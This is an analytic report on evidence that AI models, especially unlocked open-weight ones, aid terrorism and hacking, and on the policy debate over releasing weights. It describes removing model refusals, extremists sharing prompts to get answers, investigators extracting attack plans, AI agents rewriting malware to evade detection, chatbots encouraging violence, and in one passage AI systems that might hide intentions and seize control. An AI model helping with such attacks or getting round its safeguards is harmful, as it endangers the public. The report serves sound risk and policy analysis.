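A chat history can be much better evidence than a manual, because it records the person's questions, the model's answers and the time of each. Investigators can compare it with what the person later did, much as Luttig compared Perry's conduct with *Hit Man*. But the history does not show what the person would have done without the model.

Tech Against Terrorism, the non-profit behind the counter-terrorism benchmark, also tracks public cases in which AI served as an "operational assistant" in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. By July 2026 its tracker held more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The criteria seem to exclude groups that use AI only for propaganda. The organisation's announcement does not specify how much help makes a model an operational assistant, so a few background questions and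 months of detailed planning might count equally.

The number of deaths covers people who died in attacks where the attacker had used AI, whether or not the AI made any difference, and a few very deadly attacks could account for most of the total. The announcement does not separate cases involving open models from those involving closed ones, so the tracker's totals cannot show how many, if any, involved an unlocked model.

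### Four cases from 2025

Published accounts of individual cases give more detail about the help that people received.

| Case | Model | Open or closed | Unlocked? | Reported help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion in Las Vegas, January | ChatGPT | Closed | No | Finding public information on explosives, ammunition and fireworks rules |
| Palisades fire, California | ChatGPT | Closed | No | Images of burning cities; an answer about legal responsibility for a fire |
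| School stabbings in Pirkkala, Finland, May | ChatGPT | Closed | No | Research for the attack; help with a manifesto |
| Device thrown onto New York subway tracks, June | Not named | Unknown | Unknown | Help with making the device, according to the suspect |

Matthew Livelsberger, the man suspected of the Las Vegas explosion, died by suicide in it. The AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT Reportedly Referenced During Las Vegas Cybertruck Explosion Planning* describes the information he looked for as publicly available. ChatGPT may have saved him time, but he could presumably have found it with a search engine.

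The Palisades case is an even weaker example of a model providing instructions. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that the suspect asked ChatGPT who is legally responsible when a dropped cigarette starts a fire. The answer and the images of burning cities might interest a court considering the suspect's state of mind, but they would not help anyone start a fire.

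In Pirkkala, Finland, a 16-year-old used ChatGPT for nearly four months before stabbing three classmates, who survived. This account comes from court records cited by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and reported in SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks*. In December 2025 a court convicted the attacker of three attempted murders but found him not criminally responsible because of his mental state, and ordered psychiatric treatment. This is the best documented of the four cases. But stabbing someone takes little technical knowledge, so if ChatGPT had any effect, it more likely helped him plan the attack or kept his attention on it than gave him information he could not have found elsewhere.

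The subway case comes closest to the fear that a model will explain how to build a weapon. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reports that the man police arrested claimed to have "used AI" to help make the device. He may have had reasons to exaggerate or to shift the blame, and his brief claim does not show which model he used or whether its advice was any good. GNET considers it difficult to determine what specific difference AI made in the Las Vegas, Pirkkala and New York cases.

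None of these is a confirmed case of someone using an unlocked open-weight model to commit a crime, and Tech Against Terrorism's announcement does not identify one either. NPR set out to describe how people use such models but found only anecdotes, such as the unverified claim from the pro-ISIS chat room. There is public evidence that people planning violence use closed models and that some extremists are at least interested in unlocked ones.

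### Encouragement

A model can also influence someone without giving them any instructions. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow, at Windsor Castle. In conversations with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend, he had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth. A British court later convicted him of treason.

Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counter-terrorism research centre in Nebraska, told NPR that he worries more about encouragement than information. He described the cheerful tone of some abliterated models, which praise the user's idea of building a bomb, and imagined how this might affect a person with no other social contact. Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, made a similar point to DW, contrasting finding a bomb-making manual with having "a bomb-making coach".

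Unlike *The Anarchist Cookbook*, a chatbot can answer a user who is having doubts, but the effect of its encouragement is very hard to measure. In Chail's case the chatbot's replies are evidence of encouragement, but he might have gone to Windsor anyway. A person also does not need an unlocked model to get encouragement. Chail got it from an ordinary companion chatbot years before unlocking tools were common.

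### Hackers who used Claude

The evidence that criminals and spies have used models in practice is much better for hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include hacking, surveillance, influence campaigns, biological misuse, weapons development and fraud, such as a network of fake dating apps. The people involved used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved the stronger Fable or Mythos-class models, an attempt at distillation, or training another model on a stronger model's answers.

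One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. The group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, and rewrite any that was detected. Defenders normally gain time when they learn to recognise an attacker's tools, because the attacker has to build new ones. Anthropic is concerned that automation shortens or removes that delay.

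Other users were ordinary criminals seeking money. Anthropic suspects that several were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. In another operation, attackers used a single stolen credential to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

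These cases reach the last link in the chain, because the attackers broke in and stole data. They are weaker evidence about uplift, because Anthropic had no comparison group of similar attackers without a model. It assesses uplift by asking how much faster, more widely and more deeply an attacker could work with AI than without it. Its statement that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier is an informed judgement by investigators who saw the work in detail. Anthropic also chose the most notable and novel cases, so they do not show typical misuse of Claude.

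Closed models also have a mixed record. Anthropic could study these operations because they ran through its service, and it used what it learned to improve its safeguards and warn others. But it stopped several of them only after the attackers had taken large amounts of data. Some attackers also used stolen access keys for AI services, in one case for about three weeks, and banning accounts is a poor defence against people using someone else's.

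These attackers evidently did not need to unlock a model. If open-weight models can now do similar work, as the tests of GLM-5.3 suggest, the same people could switch to one, and the developer would no longer be able to see what they were doing. Anthropic notes that anyone can already download software that coordinates AI agents through the stages of an attack.

### Efficiency or transformation

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, three security researchers at Coventry University, doubt that AI has changed terrorism fundamentally. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* starts from the idea of an affordance, which is anything a tool allows a person to do, whether or not its designer intended it. The Provisional IRA, for example, found that a cheap Swiss timer made to remind motorists about parking meters was useful in bombs. The researchers argue that terrorists are inventive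 mostly with ordinary objects and rarely at the frontier of science.

They judge a technology on its capability, its availability and its effect. Generative AI clearly does well on availability. On capability, they find real gains in efficiency for propaganda and research on targets, but terrorists could already do both. They see much less evidence for automated radicalisation or new methods of attack. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s and has never demonstrated a serious ability to use them, which suggests that a lack of information was not its only problem.

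They point out that producing more propaganda does not mean persuading more people, because everyone else can produce more material too and readers' attention is limited. They also worry about the harm exaggerated fears can do. Politicians spent years warning about terrorists with cyberweapons while terrorists were killing people with knives and vehicles. No one has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

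Hadley accepts nearly all of this reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion about unlocked models. He argues that a powerful unlocked model on a private computer is close to ideal for people who prefer cheap, simple tools, and that no company can see what they do with it. That privacy addresses one reason the Coventry researchers give for terrorists' limited use of AI, which is fear of surveillance.

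But no model yet combines all the qualities of Hadley's ideal tool. The most capable open-weight models are too large for a home computer, as he acknowledges, and the small models that are cheap and private make more mistakes. His argument works best for writing, general planning and encouragement, where a small model is good enough.

The two sides also disagree about the combined effect of small improvements. Hadley thinks that a long series of modest corrections and reassurances could turn a harmless person into a bomber, and that critics imagine only a single decisive answer doing so. Broekaret and Clarke, in a Hudson Institute article on Islamic State, take a middle position. They find that AI only moderately increases the severity of the more likely scenarios, such as propaganda and operational planning, but that small efficiencies can compound over time. CSIS likewise expects the effect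 to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

Faster research can matter by itself if it changes who finishes a plan. Cutting research from three months to a week makes little difference to an organised group with money and patience, but a lone teenager might have given up in the second month. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) similarly argues that many attacks fail because of technical incompetence and poor logistics, and that easier access to information can overcome both. Easier access probably can overcome some kinds of incompetence, such as choosing an unworkable plan, but it is less likely to overcome practical difficulties like those that stopped most novices in the laboratory trial.

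The cases known so far favor the Coventry researchers' argument. In Las Vegas and Pirkkala, ChatGPT seems to have given people a more convenient way to find or do things they could have found or done without it. But those cases involved closed models from 2025, and Hadley is mainly concerned about a kind of model whose use is rarely discovered.

### Cases that leave no log

Investigators can learn about a suspect's use of ChatGPT by searching the suspect's phone or computer, asking the suspect, or obtaining records from OpenAI. The company may also notice alarming conversations. DW reports that British Columbia intends to sue OpenAI for failing to report violent ChatGPT activity by an 18-year-old who carried out a mass shooting at a school there in February 2026. If the attacker had run a model on a private computer, no company would have had any activity to report.

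Someone who runs an unlocked model on their own computer may also leave evidence, since the program can save conversations there. But the user can turn off saving or delete the conversations, and no company has a copy on its servers. If police never seize the computer, the use of AI will probably never appear in the case.

This difference can badly distort the record. In a hypothetical example, 90 people plan attacks with closed models, through an ordinary chatbot service, and 30 with unlocked models. If investigators can document the use of AI in two-thirds of the first group and a tenth of the second, the public record will contain 60 cases with closed models and three with unlocked ones. Unlocked models would account for a quarter of the plotters but less than 5% of the documented cases. Nobody knows the real figures, so researchers cannot simply correct the record for the missing cases.

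Closed models may still dominate because more plotters use them, as they are easier to use, better known and often more capable. Evidence from outside the companies also suggests this. Yuri Neves and Emily Klein, who study online extremism for a US organisation called Moonshot (not the Chinese AI developer), found extremists on messaging channels swapping prompts, discussing how to get chatbots to answer and sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. People with a satisfactory unlocked model at home would have little reason to do this. The evidence is not decisive, because people who already have such a model also have less reason to discuss the problem in channels that researchers can read.

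Arrests and prosecutions are also a lagging indicator, according to Hadley, because they reflect what people were doing months or years earlier and include only cases that led to a charge. The four cases above date from 2025, when people were publishing far fewer unlocked models each month than in the spring of 2026. Any crimes committed with the newer models may not have reached court yet.

When such a case appears, its value as evidence will depend on what investigators can recover from the suspect's computer. Saved conversations would let them compare the model's advice with the suspect's actions. If they find only the model's files, they will know that the suspect had the model but not whether it helped, much like earlier investigators who found *The Anarchist Cookbook*.

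## Expert assessments and decisions about release

A developer has to decide whether to publish a model's weights long before a court case could show what criminals did with them. Developers and governments therefore rely on expert judgement, but experts can be badly wrong, particularly about novices, as the virologists were about Active Site's laboratory trial.

### The marginal-risk argument

A common argument for releasing a capable open-weight model is that criminals could already do nearly as much without it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists six steps for checking this claim, taken from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The steps apply to OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 roughly as follows.

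| Step | The case of gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | A skilled group retrains the model to help with a biological attack or with hacking |
| Assess the risk without the release | Such a group already has other open-weight models, search engines and scientific papers |
| Assess existing defences | Suppliers screen some orders for synthetic DNA, and software companies fix flaws |
| Estimate the added risk | OpenAI's retrained version was perhaps slightly better at biology than other open-weight models |
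| Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against | Companies can fix software, but OpenAI cannot recall the weights |
| State the uncertainties and assumptions | OpenAI's retraining may fall short of the best an attacker could do |

The estimate of added risk was central to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. According to Özcan and colleagues, the company concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing open or closed models.

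Only the comparison with open models measures marginal risk, because anyone could already download those models and remove their refusals. OpenAI had kept o3 closed and never made its full abilities available to criminals. The comparison with o3 suggests that the retrained gpt-oss was below OpenAI's threshold for high risk, because o3 was stronger and still below it.

OpenAI had postponed the release in July 2025 to do more safety testing. Özcan and colleagues note that hundreds of abliterated versions have appeared since. OpenAI had already assumed in its worst-case tests that somebody would remove the refusals, so these versions do not undermine the decision to release the model.

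### Small steps and a large total

Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI used its own internal framework, without outside oversight, to measure gpt-oss against a baseline that shifts as new models are released. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. The next developer could compare a slightly better model with all three and again find that it added little.

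Suppose each release raises the expected number of successful attacks by 5% compared with the release before. No single developer has done anything that looks reckless, but after ten releases the number has risen by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), and after 20 it has more than doubled.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Bengio, compares this to the frog in slowly heating water. It proposes that companies or regulators first set a tolerable level of risk, then measure every release against it. If the limit in the example were 50% above the starting level, the ninth release would exceed it, even though that release added no more than the first.

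The example assumes that defences stay the same and that every release adds to the effect of the last, but neither is certain. The 2025 edition points out that better defences could keep marginal risk low as models improve, and a new model that replaces an old one on the same criminals' computers may add little. A fixed limit is still a better safeguard than comparing each new model with its latest rival. But nobody can count the attacks to which unlocked models have contributed, so in practice a regulator would have to base the limit on what a model can do.

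Tse and colleagues would instead base scrutiny on how a model compares with the best closed models. A release that surpassed them would need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while one well below them would need only simplified evaluation and industry self-governance. This is practical, but it has the same weakness as other comparisons. As closed models improve, an open model of a given ability moves from the strictest group to the most lenient without becoming less dangerous. Relaxing scrutiny in this way makes some sense for hacking, where defences also improve, but much less for explosives.

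Tse and colleagues also accept that a comparison on the day of release cannot show how much harm will follow, because other people may retrain the model. They cite DeepSeek-R1, whose stronger reasoning made misuse more feasible for anyone who got past the safeguards.

### Official assessments

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights at that time because it found too little evidence to justify doing so. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) recounts that the agency did this work under an executive order from President Biden, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The agency based its advice on the evidence and models of 2024, so it offers little reassurance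 about a model like GLM-5.3.

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, published in February, draws on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. In it, Bengio and colleagues conclude that open-weight models bring real benefits, that their safeguards are easier to remove than those of closed models, and that nobody can reverse a release. For a model too weak to be dangerous, they think the benefits may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept.

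They make no specific policy recommendations, but they write that developers should evaluate the risks of open-weight models before releasing them, to avoid catastrophic harm. The usual tests for closed models are not enough, they write, because other people can retrain an open model and remove its protections. They leave open who should be accountable when somebody modifies a model for a harmful purpose.

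These conclusions rest on a review of published research, not on new experiments. The finding about safeguards has held up well, since removing them still works on newer models. The estimate that open models trail closed ones by less than a year is also consistent with AISI's later figures for hacking. But the review probably understates what people can now do with open models in hacking, because it appeared before GLM-5.3 and before RAND showed that an AI agent could carry out simulated attacks with almost no expert help.

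Bengio and colleagues also point out that keeping weights private works only if nobody steals them. They knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025 but cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A thief who published the weights of a leading closed model would create the same problem as an open release, without the testing that a responsible developer does first.

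### The case for open release

People who favour publishing weights argue that closed models have drawbacks of their own and that openness lets many more people benefit from AI. They do not usually claim that misuse is impossible.

One benefit of releasing weights is that independent researchers can examine a model directly, look for flaws and test its developer's claims. Much of what is known about removing refusals comes from such work, including the experiments that traced refusal to a single direction in a model's activations. Bengio and colleagues caution that having more people examine a model makes it more likely that someone will find a flaw, but does not guarantee it.

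Open weights also spread the cost of development. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, more than most universities, small companies and governments can afford. With published weights, they can adapt a finished model to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes. *Beyond the Binary* cites an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. That estimate supports sharing software in general, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel acknowledge that there are few studies of open-weight models' economic effects.

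A hospital or a bank can run an open model on its own computers and keep its records there. A country can run one under its own laws, without depending on a foreign company or its government. The suspension of Fable 5 strengthened this argument for open models, because one letter from Washington cut off access for customers around the world.

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it argued that advanced cyber-defence tools should be available to small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software, not controlled by a few closed providers. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai plans to audit selected open-source projects and give defenders access to the model. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack on its own systems, which gives Z.ai's argument some practical support.

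Some benefits of open models require less capable models than others. An older open model can protect a hospital's records or draft letters in a minority language, so delaying the release of a more capable model harms those users fairly little. A delay would harm cyber defenders more, because they want tools at least as good as the attackers'. The argument for releasing the newest models is therefore strongest in cybersecurity, where open models have also given attackers the clearest gains.

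### Delays and uneven practice

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but planned to hold back the weights for about two weeks while it finished security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Selected partners would get access first, and only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that, as far as Wagner knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Wagner, whose employer wrote its risk framework with Z.ai, saw the delay as a sign that Chinese developers were managing the risks of open weights in a more sophisticated way.

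Two weeks is long enough for partners to find some flaws in their own software and report weaknesses in the model's refusals, but far too short for a laboratory trial with novices. Z.ai also added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but these do not cover private copies. Abliterated versions were on Hugging Face by early October.

Other developers have done less. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Meta published its most advanced models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. If one company withholds a model it considers too dangerous, another may publish a similar one that criminals can use instead. A careful developer can avoid being the first to release a dangerous ability, but it cannot by itself stop others from releasing it.

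Özcan and colleagues propose a shared system of tiers, in which more capable models would have to meet stricter conditions before release. In the most dangerous fields, some weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes. That would preserve much of their value for research, but any verified user could leak the weights, and a leaked copy would be as hard to recall as a published one.

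### What governments have done

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It was a weaker version of a draft he had rejected on 21 May, hours before a planned signing, reportedly because David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had raised concerns. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, calls the order a workable starting point.

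The order gave three agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for testing how well models can hack. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that these agencies (the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order called for a voluntary framework, due by 1 August, for working with developers before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access.

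For an open-weight model, those 30 days could be valuable, because the developer can still change the model or abandon the release. But developers can decline to take part. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly creates no licence, permit or clearance requirement for developing or distributing models. The testing covers hacking, so it would not detect a model that gave unusually good advice about explosives. Chinese companies, which publish many of the most capable open models, also have little reason to show them to US security agencies early.

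The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into or damage computers, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). This applies equally to open and closed models, but offenders are harder to identify when the model runs on a private computer.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Fable 5. The government was evidently willing to compel developers when it thought a model dangerous enough, although Fable 5 was a closed model that its developer could still withdraw.

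The European Union put more emphasis on preparation. In July 2025 it published a voluntary code to help developers comply with its AI Act. The code's core safety measures apply to both open and closed models. *Beyond the Binary* says the code encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model, because developers can hardly monitor open models after release. The warnings can help businesses avoid weakening a model's refusals by accident, but they will not deter someone who does it on purpose.

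### Whether to wait for a warning

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay, argues that people should press for pre-emptive action only when the first sign of trouble would come too late to act on. It therefore supports early action against AI systems that might seize control, because such systems would hide their intentions, but not against criminals who use open models to hack.

This position is reasonable for fraud and most hacking, where the first cases do limited damage and defenders can learn from them. It is weaker for open models than for closed ones, because a government that acts after a warning can stop the next release but cannot withdraw the model that caused the harm. It also does not apply to biological weapons, because the first successful attack might be a disaster.

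Judgements about whether to release open-weight models depend on values as well as evidence. The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* acknowledges that its overall view depends substantially on a greater fear of AI systems escaping human control than of people misusing them. Somebody who cared mainly about terrorism could accept the same facts and reach a different conclusion.

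### Hadley's proposals

Hadley, of Tech Against Terrorism, wants developers to try to remove the refusals from their own models before publishing the weights, and to report the results. If the refusals can be removed and the model is highly capable, he thinks a controlled release, or no release, may be proportionate. In his view, a competent team could test a leading model in a few weeks.

Hadley knows of no major open-weight release whose developer has published such a test. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss came closer than Hadley's statement suggests, but they were an exception. When developers skip the test, outsiders have to find the answer after release.

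In TamperBench, at least one form of tampering worked on every model, so almost any capable model would fail Hadley's test. The release decision would then depend on how capable a model must be before failure matters, but Hadley sets no threshold. A low threshold would block most of the leading open releases, although he considers open models among the most valuable developments in the field. Passing would also prove little, because attackers can keep trying for years after the developer's few weeks of testing.

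A few weeks of testing is a small burden for Meta or Alibaba but could be a serious one for a university group. Regulators could spare most small developers by exempting models no more capable than those already available, but this would again rely on the marginal-risk argument, whose baseline shifts as more capable models are released.

Hadley also calls for an internationally agreed benchmark within months, with terrorism as a separate category. It would score a model's willingness to help separately from the usefulness of its answers, because the two kinds of failure need different remedies. Specialists in each kind of harm would design the tests and publish the results. Hadley runs such a benchmark, so he has a stake in the proposal. If specialists also published the questions, developers could train models to refuse those questions without making the models much safer.

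His remaining proposal concerns the companies between a published model and its users, including download sites, firms that rent out computers and services that run models for customers. He thinks the services that run models are especially well placed to check customers who use unlocked models on a large scale. Such checks would be most useful for very large models, which few people can run at home. Bengio and colleagues think removing models from download sites significantly hinders many casual offenders, but not motivated ones.

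Duties on hosts would not affect copies on private computers. A firm that only rents out computers might have to inspect its customers' work to learn which model they were running, which would damage the privacy that attracts honest customers to open models. Sellers could also move to a country without such duties, as Hadley recognises. The duties would probably reduce the number of casual users and raise prices for the rest, which would be worthwhile if the checks were not too intrusive.

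### The Belfer Center's predictions

In October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Casper, Kamachee and colleagues. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and try to explain how it happened. The paper examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and ends with nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

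Stephen Casper told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that he and his co-authors define a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They took these thresholds from laws on advanced AI. Casper expects such an event to involve biology, chemistry or hacking, and to result from either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

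| Casper's expectation | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The attack will involve biology, chemistry or hacking | AI makes a decisive contribution to a conventional bombing or shooting of that size first |
| The model will be open-weight, or closed with poor safeguards | The attacker gets decisive help from a closed model with strong safeguards |

The prediction about the model is hard to refute as it stands, because almost any closed model that had helped a terrorist would look poorly safeguarded after the attack. A fair test would require defining "poorly safeguarded" beforehand, for instance by how long skilled testers take to get past the protections. The prediction also covers so many models that its coming true would reveal little about open weights. A prediction that the attacker will use an unlocked open-weight model would be more likely to turn out wrong, but also more informative.

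Recent evidence supports taking the risk from closed models seriously. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes a US Government Accountability Office finding, reported on 18 November, that its investigators could get a workable plan for a terrorist attack from each of four closed products: Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. An attack requires more than a viable plan, and many plans need no special knowledge, so the finding is better evidence that the models' refusals are weak than that the models make attackers more capable.

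Juelich, who co-wrote the Belfer paper, also interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram in 2025 and early 2026. They said the group had begun using AI years earlier, and Juelich describes AI as now part of its combat and daily operations. These first-hand accounts are more direct evidence than most expert opinion about terrorists, and they make it harder to argue that terrorists' use of AI is mostly hypothetical. But former members may misremember or exaggerate, and their accounts do not establish how many attacks would have failed without AI.

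Investigators are less likely to discover the use of an unlocked model on a private computer, so the first major case the public hears about could involve a closed model even if an open one had contributed to an earlier attack.
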